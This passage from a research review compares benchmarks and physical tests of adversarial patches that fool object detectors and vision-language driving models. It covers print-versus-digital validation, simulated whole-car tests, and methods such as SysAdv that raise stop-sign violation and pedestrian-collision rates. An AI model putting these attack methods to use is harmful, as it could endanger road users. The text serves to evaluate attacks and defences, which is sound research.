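| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple test gave a higher attack success rate in every row. It also ranked the types of sign differently, so researchers cannot correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simple test can also understate the benefit of a defence. With the small patch, adversarial training reduced the attack success rate against YOLOF only modestly in the simple test, but by two thirds on REAP-S.

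Lighting explains much of the difference. Without relighting, attacks succeeded 23 percentage points more often against YOLOF and 14 points more often against Faster R-CNN. A likely reason is that a pasted patch keeps the full contrast of a computer screen, which a sign in a real street rarely has. Simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on signs are less effective than previously believed. This is true of the small patch, but the large patches still defeated every undefended detector more than 80% of the time. They argue that large patches are less of a threat because they are conspicuous. A human driver might notice such a patch and find it suspicious, but a driverless car has no one to do this.

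Hingun and colleagues tested only one defence, adversarial training. On the main version of REAP, with 100 types of sign, the trained Faster R-CNN missed 3.8% of signs with a small patch, compared with 15.4% for the undefended model, and was no less accurate on clean images. Oddly, the trained DINO missed more signs without a patch (9.4%) than with one (1.8%). Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches. If it had learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, an attacker might be able to make it detect false signs by sticking patches elsewhere. REAP can't test for this because it puts patches only on signs.

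Because the defence did so well, Hingun and colleagues tried stronger attacks. Computing a separate patch for each sign raised the ASR from 5.1% to 16.0% against the trained Faster R-CNN, and from 0.1% to 2.7% against the trained DINO. Transfer attacks were mostly weaker. They call the models robust only tentatively and ask for further research. Later, in August 2023, they added the version of the benchmark with 100 types of sign.

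### Billboards and trucks in a simulator

The other three benchmarks use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. A user can choose the streets, the weather and the camera position, and CARLA supplies the correct answers, such as the distance to every object.

*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that generates test images in the CARLA simulator, with a patch on a roadside billboard or on the back of a truck. The published images cover nine billboard scenes, three of them with two patches, and one truck scene. They support four tasks: detecting objects, locating them in three dimensions with two cameras, estimating depth from one camera, and semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian.

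For each situation, the tool records 100 images from different positions near the billboard, with other cars and pedestrians placed at random. Nesti and colleagues used these images to compute a white-box patch for each network, then loaded the patch into CARLA, which renders it with the same light and perspective as the rest of the scene. The tool then uses the same random seed to produce three sets of 50 test images, one with the adversarial patch, one with a random pattern and one with no patch. Corresponding images in the three sets differ only in what is on the billboard, so any difference in the network's output must come from the patch.

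The car's position and the surrounding traffic vary between images, but the weather does not. Nesti and colleagues tried five mild weather settings, from a clear noon to light rain, and found that they had little effect on the attacks, so they used a clear noon for the remaining tests. They left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on those conditions.

CARLA-GEAR is the only one of the three simulator benchmarks that compares defences. Three of the defences, Zmask, FPDA and HyperNeuron, raise an alarm when they find unusually strong signals inside the network. Each one's score is the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Zmask was the most consistent, but all three did poorly in two of the billboard situations and on the truck. Nesti and colleagues had not expected this, given the defences' earlier results.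 The poor scores suggest that the developers' own tests had missed some difficult scenes.

Nesti and colleagues also tested Zmask and LGS, two methods for masking the patch. For DDRNet, a segmentation network, the patch did little damage in six of the ten situations, and in those six the defence made the output worse. For object detection, the attack barely changed the usual AP score, even though its effect was visible in the images. One possible reason is that CARLA labels objects in such fine detail, including partly hidden ones, that a detector scores poorly even without an attack. They therefore call for new metrics and describe their datasets as a first step towards a benchmark. They did not test attacks designed to beat the defences.

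Other researchers have since used the scenes. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) introduces a defence that uses several views of a scene, and includes tests in one of the two-billboard situations, with objects added at random. A single photograph would not be enough for such a test, because the defence needs views of the patch from more than one position.

### Painted cars and people

The Discrete and Continuous Instant-level (DCI) dataset is for testing vehicle detectors against patterns that cover a car's whole body. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*. They created the images with two programs. CARLA draws the street and sends the camera position to a second renderer, which draws the car and can also calculate gradients for the attacker. *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle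 Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the dataset, explains that in earlier work the car had the same lighting in sunshine and at night. For DCI, CARLA therefore also sends the colour, strength and direction of the light.

One part of the dataset samples more than 20,000 positions, with 40 viewing angles and 15 distances. The other follows seven scenes, such as leaving a parking lot or turning at a junction, at noon, at night and at sunset in wet conditions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues measured how three attacks affected the AP of three detectors, but they tested no defences. The strongest attack, ASA, lowered AP by an average of 14.5 points, about twice as much as the other two. YOLOv6 lost about 7 points on average and YOLOv3 about 13.

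These averages hide some odd results. In the turning scene at noon, YOLOv3 had an AP of 42 for the ordinary car and between 56 and 70 for the three attacked ones, so every attack made the car easier to detect. In the parking lot, the average AP was only about 30 before any attack. Something other than the adversarial pattern was evidently making detection difficult, so a change in AP in such scenes is a poor measure of robustness.

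Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report that results within a scene were similar in different weather, but their figures include large exceptions. YOLOv3's AP on the ordinary car at the traffic circle was 77 at noon and 39 at night. They also suggest that attacks may be approaching a limit, but three attacks are weak evidence for that, especially as Jiang and colleagues describe training the patterns in a single pass through the data.

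Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a much larger benchmark, *PADetBench*. They tested 20 published attacks on cars and people, plus three on traffic signs, against 48 detectors. For each of the 20 main attacks they generated 7,200 images, one for every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Every attack appears in the same scenes under the same light, alongside an unmodified object and one covered in random noise.

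Their main metric is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. They also report an ASR, but it is not a share of trials:

ASR = 1 − (recall under attack / recall without attack)

If a detector finds 90% of ordinary cars and 45% of painted ones, the ASR is 50%. The ASR is negative if the attack makes objects easier to find, which happened with some attacks on people. This ASR is therefore not comparable with the one from REAP. Recall ignores false detections, but the benchmark also calculates AP.

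Attacks on cars reduced average recall by up to half, depending on the detector, while attacks on people reduced it by less than a fifth. Lian and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the design of the patterns, because those for cars cover a three-dimensional object and most of those for people are flat. Newer detectors, including recent YOLO models, resisted most attacks. A detector's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its robustness to attacks.

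These are mostly transfer attacks, because Lian and colleagues used published patterns instead of computing new ones for each detector. The results show how well old patterns work on new detectors, and a white-box attacker could do better. The median ASR for AdvTexture, the strongest attack on people, was only 7%. By contrast, the adversarial clothes that Zhang, Hu and colleagues made for one detector nearly always hid the wearer from it.

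In a test with cameras all around the car, Faster R-CNN detected 85% of ordinary cars, 45% of cars covered in random noise as a control, and 35% of cars painted with ACTIVE, one of the strongest attacks. Most of the loss came from the car having a strange surface, and the optimised pattern added only ten percentage points. Without the control, the whole loss would seem to come from the attack.

The traffic sign test is smaller and varies only the distance. The strongest of its three attacks, RP2, lowered recall by 1 to 7 points, depending on the detector. On REAP, where the attacker computed RP2 against the detector under test, it did about as well as that benchmark's main attack. The contrast suggests that access to the detector makes an attack much more effective, although the two benchmarks also differ in their signs, patch sizes and scenes.

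### Realism against control

A photograph records real materials, real light and a real camera, but only from one viewpoint and at one moment. APRICOT users therefore cannot test whether a patch would still have worked an hour later or from two metres further back. REAP lets users change the patch, but the street and the camera position remain fixed. In a simulator, users can change one condition at a time and repeat the scene exactly, but the materials, the camera and the streets are all artificial. A patch loaded into CARLA, for example, has none of the colour errors that printing introduces.

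| Benchmark | What users can change | Defences tested by its developers | Check against printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | Detector, defence | Patch detectors, anomaly checks | The images show printed patches |
| REAP | Detector, defence, patch | Adversarial training | 44 matched pairs, compared by corner position and pixel value |
| CARLA-GEAR | Detector, defence, patch, scene, weather | Zmask, LGS, FPDA, HyperNeuron | None reported |
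| DCI | Detector, defence, car pattern | None | None reported |
| PADetBench | Detector, defence, object, pattern, scene, weather | None | None reported |

The measured effect of weather depends on which conditions a benchmark includes. Nesti and colleagues found that weather had little effect on attacks, but they had excluded the harshest conditions. Lian and colleagues included them, and found that attacks grew stronger when they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and long distances. Without those conditions, they also closely reproduced published results. The ACTIVE attack left YOLOv7 with a score of 41, compared with 42 in the original paper. This is good evidence that other groups can repeat a simulated test, but it does not show that the simulation matches a real street.

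Simulated images that look real to people may still affect detectors differently from photographs, because people and detectors respond to different features. Lian and colleagues invite readers to pick out the simulated images from a set, then reveal that all of them are simulated. Nesti and colleagues, however, found a clear mismatch between CARLA images and the photographs on which networks are trained, and had to adjust three of their networks to the simulator before testing them. If a detector already struggles with simulated images, it may look more vulnerable than it would on the road, or the attack may seem to improve its performance, as in some DCI scenes.

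Some checks against real objects are fairly cheap. *RAUCA* (2024) introduces another attack on car detectors and tests it by sticking a printed pattern, designed in CARLA, on a 1:12 scale model of an Audi. It tests four earlier patterns the same way, including two of the three used in DCI, with photographs of the models taken at different times of day. A model car does not reproduce the distances or reflections of a full-sized one, but the test does include the effects of printing and a real camera. Simulators can also run closed-loop tests, and researchers already use CARLA with complete driving agents, as in *AD$^2$* (2026), but closed-loop driving does not make the simulated patch more realistic. To measure how realistic the patch is, researchers would have to run the same detector on photographs and on rendered copies of the same scenes, and count how often it makes the same mistake.

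## Printed patches measured against their digital copies

Researchers disagree about whether a pasted or rendered patch predicts how well a printed one will work. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), which introduces a defence for object detectors, argues that digital images are the harder test because printing, light and distance usually weaken an attack. If that is right, a defence that works on overlays should also work on the road. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches still worked when printed and placed in real scenes, while other groups have found printed copies much weaker than the originals. These tests differ in their patches, light, cameras and viewpoints, any of which can change the result.

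### Ink, paper and camera

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) computed patches to hide five objects, including a stop sign and a cup, from two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch and 0.66 with the patches pasted digitally into the pictures. When the researchers printed the same patches on an industrial printer costing about $35,000 and stuck them on the objects, the average confidence was 0.90, a drop less than a quarter as large as the digital one.

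These figures are confidence scores, not attack success rates. Against YOLOv3, the pasted patch lowered confidence in the stop sign only from 1.00 to 0.82, so most systems would have accepted the detection even in the digital test. Biton and colleagues ran both attacks with the default settings of a software library, and a more careful attacker's patch might have lost less of its effect when printed.

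To explain the loss, they compared the digital patches with photographs of the printed ones, taken with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, but this measure counts a pixel as different even if its value changes by one step out of 255. When they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds in constant laboratory light, 78.26% of the pixels still differed from one picture to the next, so most of the 99.34% could arise without printing.

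The largest change in any one pixel is a little more informative, averaging 221 steps between the digital and printed patches and 75 between repeated photographs. Ordinary camera noise evidently doesn't account for the whole difference, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the ink from the effects of the light and the camera.

An attack may still work after a large change in the patch's colour. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) digitally altered patches to imitate printing and photography errors, then pasted them into 1,000 pictures. Each picture was one trial, and the attack succeeded if a classifier returned the attacker's chosen label. The table shows the success rates for an ordinary bright patch and for a muted one designed to be less conspicuous.

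| Change to the patch | Bright patch | Muted patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| Same amount added to every colour value | 90.8% | 75.3% |
| Random colour drift of 10% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| Random colour drift of 20% | 83.3% | 27.3% |
| Slight blur | 47.8% | 10.1% |

Shifting all the colours did not weaken either patch, even though it changes every pixel. Slight blur roughly halved the bright patch's success rate, which suggests that fine texture matters more than exact colour. The muted patch was much more fragile. Digital tests may therefore exaggerate the danger of muted patches more than bright ones, although Shao tested a classifier and only simulated these errors.

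Printers distort colours systematically. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the colours they had requested. The median error was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, on which a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also about 46% less saturated than requested.

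They then computed patches for the roofs of vehicles seen from the air. Some patches could use evenly spaced digital colours and others only colours the printer could reproduce, with all other settings equal. In simulated images, the printable colours made the attack stronger against three of six standard segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors, with no clear difference for most of the others.

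The choice of hues had a larger effect. Three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation, but different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against one model. The usual non-printability score cannot explain this difference, because it measures only how far each colour is from the nearest printable one.

The camera's image processor also changes the picture before the detector receives it, by adjusting tones, sharpening and removing noise. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that fool a classifier when the picture comes from one camera but don't fool the same classifier when it comes from another. The physical results in APRICOT and in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues come from phone cameras, so they may not hold for car cameras.

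An attacker can avoid many of these losses by optimising the patch in the physical world. Biton and colleagues repeatedly projected a pattern onto an object, photographed it, and used the photograph to improve the pattern. For a small stop sign 1.5 metres away, the printed patch left YOLOv3's confidence at 1.00, while the projected one reduced it to zero. The comparison favours the projector, whose light also spilled onto the surroundings. The method also needs a stationary object with a suitable surface. Even so, the result shows that a digital patch's failure in print is a poor guide to the strongest physical attack.

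### Viewpoint and coloured light

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, changed one condition at a time in a fixed indoor scene and tried to reproduce each change digitally. The scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. A printed patch placed among them was meant to stop the YOLOv3 detector from finding any of them. Schack and colleagues used a light sensor, a lamp with adjustable colour and two webcams, the second to check that the brightness and colour results did not depend on the camera. They measured the detector's performance by mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over the types of object, so a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

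The printed and digital patches both worked when rotated about 40 degrees around two axes, but stopped working beyond about 20 degrees around the third. Both also worked better when larger. The digital patch was stronger overall, so the digital test showed how the effect would change with the viewpoint but overestimated its strength.

Brightness was harder to reproduce. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure time, so brighter light could overexpose the picture. The printed patch lost its effect when the picture was overexposed, while the digital patch worked equally well at every brightness. Automatic exposure would prevent some of this, but Schack and colleagues point out that overexposure is a common problem in driving.

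Coloured light caused the largest difference. In one lighting condition, the detector's mAP was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one, so the digital test greatly overstated the attack's strength. Under some blue and violet light, the printed patch stopped working altogether.

A likely reason is that a coloured lamp affects each surface differently. Under blue light, white paper looks blue but a red area looks almost black, whereas a digital hue adjustment shifts every colour by the same amount. Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose the best adjustment of hue, brightness, contrast and saturation for the whole picture, but the gap between 0.40 and 0.14 remained even with these adjustments.

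That network had only 23 training pictures and one test picture, so a better digital model of coloured light may still be possible, but the result casts doubt on simple adjustments to the whole image. REAP adjusts only the brightness and contrast of its patches, so it cannot reproduce the orange light of a sunset or some street lamps.

Digital tests can rank attacks incorrectly as well as exaggerate their effect. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide cars from an overhead camera, using either a patch on the roof or long strips on the ground around the car. The strips worked best in digital images, reducing the detector's score by up to 85.5%. The roof patch worked best in print, reducing the score by about 66% to 80%, which Woo and Lee attribute to the patch being more consistently visible. Adding simulated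 weather while computing some patches did not reliably make them stronger.

### Rebuilding a real scene

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to check a rendered patch against a printed one. Yuan and Zhang wanted the control of a simulator but with real streets, so they rebuilt scenes from photographs.

1. **Reconstruct the scene.** The researcher photographs an object from many sides without a patch. Software then represents the scene as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, and adjusts their position, shape, colour and opacity until they reproduce the photographs. This technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, can then draw the scene from viewpoints that nobody photographed.
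2. **Compute the patch.** An existing attack method produces a patch for one picture, called the anchor view.
3. **Embed the patch.** The software recolours the blobs on the object's surface and adds new ones for the fine detail of the patch.
4. **Render and test.** The software draws the scene from many positions, and the model under attack processes each picture.

The third step is the difficult one because only the anchor view shows what the patched object should look like. Many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that view, including one in which the patch floats in front of the sign. Yuan and Zhang therefore fit a flat plane to the front of the object and keep the new blobs close to it. They also penalise any change outside the patch, in the anchor view and in other views of the clean scene.

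The purpose is to measure the operational envelope of a finished patch, which Yuan and Zhang define as:

E = { θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1 }

Here θ is one viewing condition, made up of the camera's direction, its position relative to the object and its lens settings. Θ is the full range of conditions in the test, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In practice, the researchers sample many conditions and report the success rate for each range of distances and angles.

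The idea that a patch works only from certain positions is almost as old as physical attacks on signs. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued that an altered stop sign would fool a detector at some distances but not others, so a car could take a majority vote over many frames. The argument depends on how large the range of positions is from which the attack works and where on the approach that range lies, which a single success rate does not measure.

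To check the renders, Yuan and Zhang made matched captures in seven scenes. Three contained road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), and the others contained a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed each patch, attached it to the object and took photographs from different positions, averaging about 305 per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the patched scene from there. They also made an overlay by warping the patch and pasting it onto a render of the clean scene.

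A trial was one picture, and the attack succeeded if a Vision Transformer, a common type of image classifier, returned the label the attacker wanted. Yuan and Zhang scored the agreement as:

consistency = 1 − |ASR in renders − ASR in photographs|

If a patch succeeds in 50% of renders and 60% of photographs, the consistency is 90%. Over all the pictures, consistency was 99.3% for AdvScene and 93.5% for the overlays, so even the crude overlay method looks good by this measure.

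### Errors that cancel out

The overall figures hide large errors, because a rate that is too high in one group of pictures can cancel out one that is too low in another. The table shows the attack success rate in each of the eight groups.

| Distance | Angle from the front | Printed patch | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
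| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All pictures | All angles | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The average consistency across the eight groups, weighted equally, is 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for the overlays. AdvScene is still clearly better, but its typical error is about six percentage points rather than under one.

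The overlays matched the printed patch least closely in close pictures taken from the side, where the overlay succeeded in 59.9% of pictures and the printed patch almost never did. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the overlay still looking as if it faces the camera, when a real patch would appear narrow and distorted. But at similar angles and slightly greater distances, the printed patch succeeded in 66.9% of pictures, a jump that distance alone can hardly explain. The groups probably contain different mixtures of the seven objects, so the extreme error may come from only one or two scenes.

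In six of the eight groups, the printed patch succeeded more often than the overlay, so digital images are not always the harder test for a defence. By contrast, the printed patches of Biton and colleagues were weak. The difference may arise because Yuan and Zhang varied the colour, brightness and viewpoint while computing their patches, though they also attacked a different kind of model.

Even within one group, the printed and rendered patches can have equal success rates without succeeding in the same pictures. The printed patch could fool the classifier in one half of the photographs and the rendered patch in the other half, and the consistency would still be 100%. Taken alone, the overall rates of 45.3% and 46.0% would allow the two outcomes to agree in as few as 9% of the pairs, though the true figure is surely much higher, given the results in most groups. A better measure would be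 the share of matched pairs in which the attack succeeds in both pictures or fails in both.

### The distances that matter for braking

Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene was less accurate than the overlays. In nearly frontal pictures, the rendered patch succeeded 42.2% of the time and the printed one 24.7%. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera's position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They treat the renders as reliable only at short and medium distances.

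A car must recognise a stop sign before it comes within braking distance, about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. AdvScene performed worst in the matched captures closest to this situation. Sign size has also caused trouble for attackers. Wang and colleagues found that earlier attacks had been optimised for signs that appeared at different sizes in the image from those a real car camera would record on its approach.

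The validation also used a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture, rather than the kind of detector that driving systems use. A patch that changes the label a classifier gives to a large, centred sign may not stop a detector from finding a small one.

Yuan and Zhang then tested two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, in reconstructions of 28 driving scenes recorded by Waymo. To exclude cases in which the detector would have missed the sign anyway, they subtracted the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one. The patches worked in some views, but their effect fell quickly as the camera moved. The range of views in which they worked was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only, and it differed between the two detectors. The findings are plausible, but they were not confirmed with printed patches, and a car's camera seldom comes within 3 metres of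 a sign.

Yuan and Zhang compared ways of computing the patch across 59 scenes, each built around a single object. Patches optimised without random transformations hardly worked away from the anchor view. Geometric transformations such as rotation and scaling provided most of the improvement, while blur or camera noise alone provided almost none. The penalty for unprintable colours also made little difference, but this is weak evidence about printed patches because no printer had altered the colours in the renders.

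### How much physical evidence is enough

Yuan and Zhang compared about 2,100 pictures, but of only seven objects. Hundreds of photographs of one sign give detailed evidence of how its patch behaves, but little evidence about other signs. The results also don't cover changes in weather, motion blur or the reflections of different materials.

For their aerial study, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal, at distances scaled to match a camera tens of metres up. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal. Because the sample is small, this result could mislead readers into concluding that the attack fails in print.

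The printed decal had no successes in 21 trials, but its true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% at the 95% confidence level, above the 12.1% rate in simulation. The physical test therefore could not show whether the printed decal was weaker than the simulated one, as Shrestha and colleagues say. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, which weakens the evidence further. The one success in the session came at a height below the simulated range, and they had excluded pictures taken there from the calculation.

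The simulations also show why a physical test needs a control. Detectors missed between 2.9% and 6.8% of vehicles with an adversarial decal, and between 1.1% and 4.9% of vehicles with an ordinary design of the same size. Covering part of the vehicle accounted for between half and nine tenths of the attack's apparent effect.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a laboratory test that used a black screen and a random pattern as controls. The researchers set up life-sized cardboard figures in controlled light and showed the patches on a digital screen, so they could change the pattern without moving anything. The paper criticises earlier studies for presenting isolated successes and for reporting success rates over video frames in a way that does not allow a fair comparison between patches. A screen makes the comparison fairer, but it emits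 light and has no printing errors, so it cannot replace a printed patch.

### Validating a defence

All these comparisons concern attacks. A simulation that correctly predicts how often a patch succeeds may still mispredict how well a defence works, because the defence may respond to image features that hardly affect the detector. For example, Shrestha and colleagues suspect that defences such as LGS, which rely on sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, would find it harder to detect patches limited to printable colours and coarse shapes. Neither they nor Yuan and Zhang tested any defence.

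The quantity to validate is the benefit of the defence:

benefit = ASR without the defence − ASR with the defence

Suppose a patch succeeds in 60% of photographs and 60% of renders without a defence. With the defence, it succeeds in 40% of the photographs but 10% of the renders. Testing only on renders would then overestimate the defence's benefit as 50 percentage points instead of 20. Measuring this gap requires running the defence on both pictures in each matched pair. Researchers would also need pairs without a patch, because flaws in a render could set off false alarms that a photograph would not, or the reverse.

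Errors on ordinary objects can change the ranking of defences, as happened to PAD in the printed test by Zheng and colleagues. This possibility weakens the argument that digital tests are harder, because a defence that erases the pedestrian fails even against a weaker attack. The result is not conclusive, because the photographs and the digital images showed different scenes. Testing printed and digital patches in the same scenes would show whether PAD failed because of the printing or the scenes.

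A defence also changes the conditions under which an attack works. It may stop an attack from the side, where the patch is already weak, but do little from the front. In the photographs by Zheng and colleagues, defended detectors did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, with AP scores 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. A stop sign usually faces an approaching car at about that angle.

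## Whole driving systems under attack in simulation and on test vehicles

Several other parts of the car can keep a detector's mistake from changing how the car drives. The tracker bridges gaps of a few frames, the control software may reject a steering command that breaks its rules, and data from a map, satellite positioning or radar may contradict the camera's.

Few researchers have tested attacks on this whole chain. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for papers from 2017 to January 2024 on attacks against autonomous vehicles, including drones. They found 9,748 papers and kept 21 that attacked a deep learning model and reported what the vehicle then did. They probably missed some, because they began by excluding most publication venues. The later stages of the chain can protect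 a vehicle, but they can also be a weakness. One of the 21 papers introduces SlowTrack, which creates false boxes to slow down detection and tracking, and reports crashes in 95% of attempts.

### Five attacks and no missed stop signs

Wang and colleagues tested five attack-detector pairs, using three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE). They printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns and filmed them with a phone on sunny days, along the path a car would take. They divided the approach, from 45 metres to 4 metres, into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign, using at least 400 frames per range.

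They then drove a car towards a stop sign in the SVL driving simulator. In each frame, the software deleted the correct detection of the sign with a probability equal to the detector's miss rate for the printed sign at that distance. The tracker, planner and controllers used the remaining detections. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine ranges. For the attacked signs, this share is the ASR.

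| Detector | Attack | Ordinary sign missed | Attacked sign missed (ASR) | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0 of 30 |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0 of 30 |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0 of 30 |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0 of 30 |

The car stopped every time. YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car, travelling at 30 miles per hour, had to brake, so the tracker registered the sign in time.

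Much of the gap between the component and system results comes from how Wang and colleagues counted success, which included signs that the detector missed even without a patch. YOLOv2 never found an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and the patch accounted for less than five percentage points of its 71.2%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. REAP avoids this problem by counting only signs that the detector finds without a patch.

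The result also depends on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour with different tracker settings and braking rates. When the car braked hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it always stopped. When it braked at 3.4, it ran past the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. At the gentler rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 detected the unpatched sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so some of these violations might have happened without a patch.

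Pedestrians were at greater risk than the stop sign results suggest. An existing attack printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average. The collision rate ranged from 0% at low speed with two of the detectors to 100% at higher speeds with YOLOv2.

### Patches designed for the approach

Wang and colleagues argue that the earlier stop sign attacks failed partly because their designers had ignored how a car approaches a sign. The designers had typically trained their patches on signs of many sizes, with each size equally likely. In a camera image, the size of a sign in pixels is:

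s = f · L / D

Here L is the sign's real size, D its distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. As a car approaches at constant speed, the sign's image grows slowly at first and quickly at the end, so the number of frames the car records at each size is proportional to 1/s². It records about four times as many frames with the sign around 40 pixels wide as with it around 80.

The paper's own method, SysAdv, changes existing attacks in two ways. It trains the patch on sizes in these realistic proportions, and only on distances that can affect the outcome. The nearest distance is the braking distance, since detecting the sign any later can't prevent a violation. The furthest is where the detector begins to find an ordinary sign.

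With both changes, violations rose from zero to an average of about 70% over six combinations of attack and speed. The rates ranged from 10% to 100%, and the lowest rate required a further change to smooth the pattern. Used separately, the two changes gave averages of only 20% and 28%. The six combinations leave out RP2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour because Wang and colleagues included only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. But their main results list no violations for an ordinary sign at those speeds, so the two sets of results conflict.

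The attack success rate (ASR) within the critical distances predicted the car's behaviour better than the overall ASR. For FTE on YOLOv5, the overall ASR rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, still below RP2's original 71.2%. But within the critical distances it more than doubled, from 26.6% to 57.4%, and violations at 35 miles per hour went from none to all ten runs. A component-level test could therefore be much more informative if it reported results by distance.

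### Missed frames in a row

The simulation of Wang and colleagues deletes detections independently in each frame, as if by repeated tosses of a weighted coin. A tracker forgets a sign only after several misses in a row, so this assumption has a large effect. With a miss rate of 70%, the chance of missing a given ten frames in a row is:

- **Independent misses:** 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%
- **Perfectly correlated misses:** 70%

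Apollo's tracker drops an object after six missed frames in a row, while one research tracker in Wang and colleagues' tests waits for 40. If the detector misses a sign in 70% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing six given frames in a row is 12%, and the probability of missing 40 is below one in a million. A long memory, which some commercial cars also have for signs, therefore appears to give almost complete protection in this case. The tracker's memory makes no difference if the detector instead misses the sign throughout 70% of approaches.

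Real misses probably fall in between. At 30 miles per hour and 20 frames per second, a car moves only 67 centimetres between frames, so successive images show the sign from nearly the same angle in nearly the same light. Wang and colleagues account for distance by using a different miss rate for each distance range, but they don't account for conditions that last a whole approach, such as glare on the sign.

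Ignoring correlations between frames probably makes moderate attacks look too weak, but could make very strong ones look too reliable. An improved patch that hides the sign in 93% of frames will almost certainly defeat the tracker if the misses are independent, but it may fail on 7% of approaches if they are perfectly correlated. Replaying the actual sequence of hits and misses from the videos would remove the need to assume independence.

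The same problem affects tests of defences. Suppose a defence cuts the miss rate from 70% to 40%. If misses are independent, the chance of six in a row falls from 12% to 0.4%, so even a mediocre defence would nearly eliminate missed signs. But if the remaining misses all occur on the same approaches, the car would still fail to register the sign on 40% of approaches.

### Driving models that use language

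Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which describes the camera image in words and recommends an action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these models in CARLA: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. One patch, on a bus shelter, was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and the other, on a motorway billboard, to make it turn right into a concrete barrier. The attack was black-box and took about 6,000 queries per patch.

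Here the ASR is the share of frames, across all approaches to a patch, in which the model recommended the dangerous action. The overall ASR was between 73.5% and 76.0%, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack. Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, but they do not report collisions, so the results don't show how often a car following the models' recommendations would have crashed.

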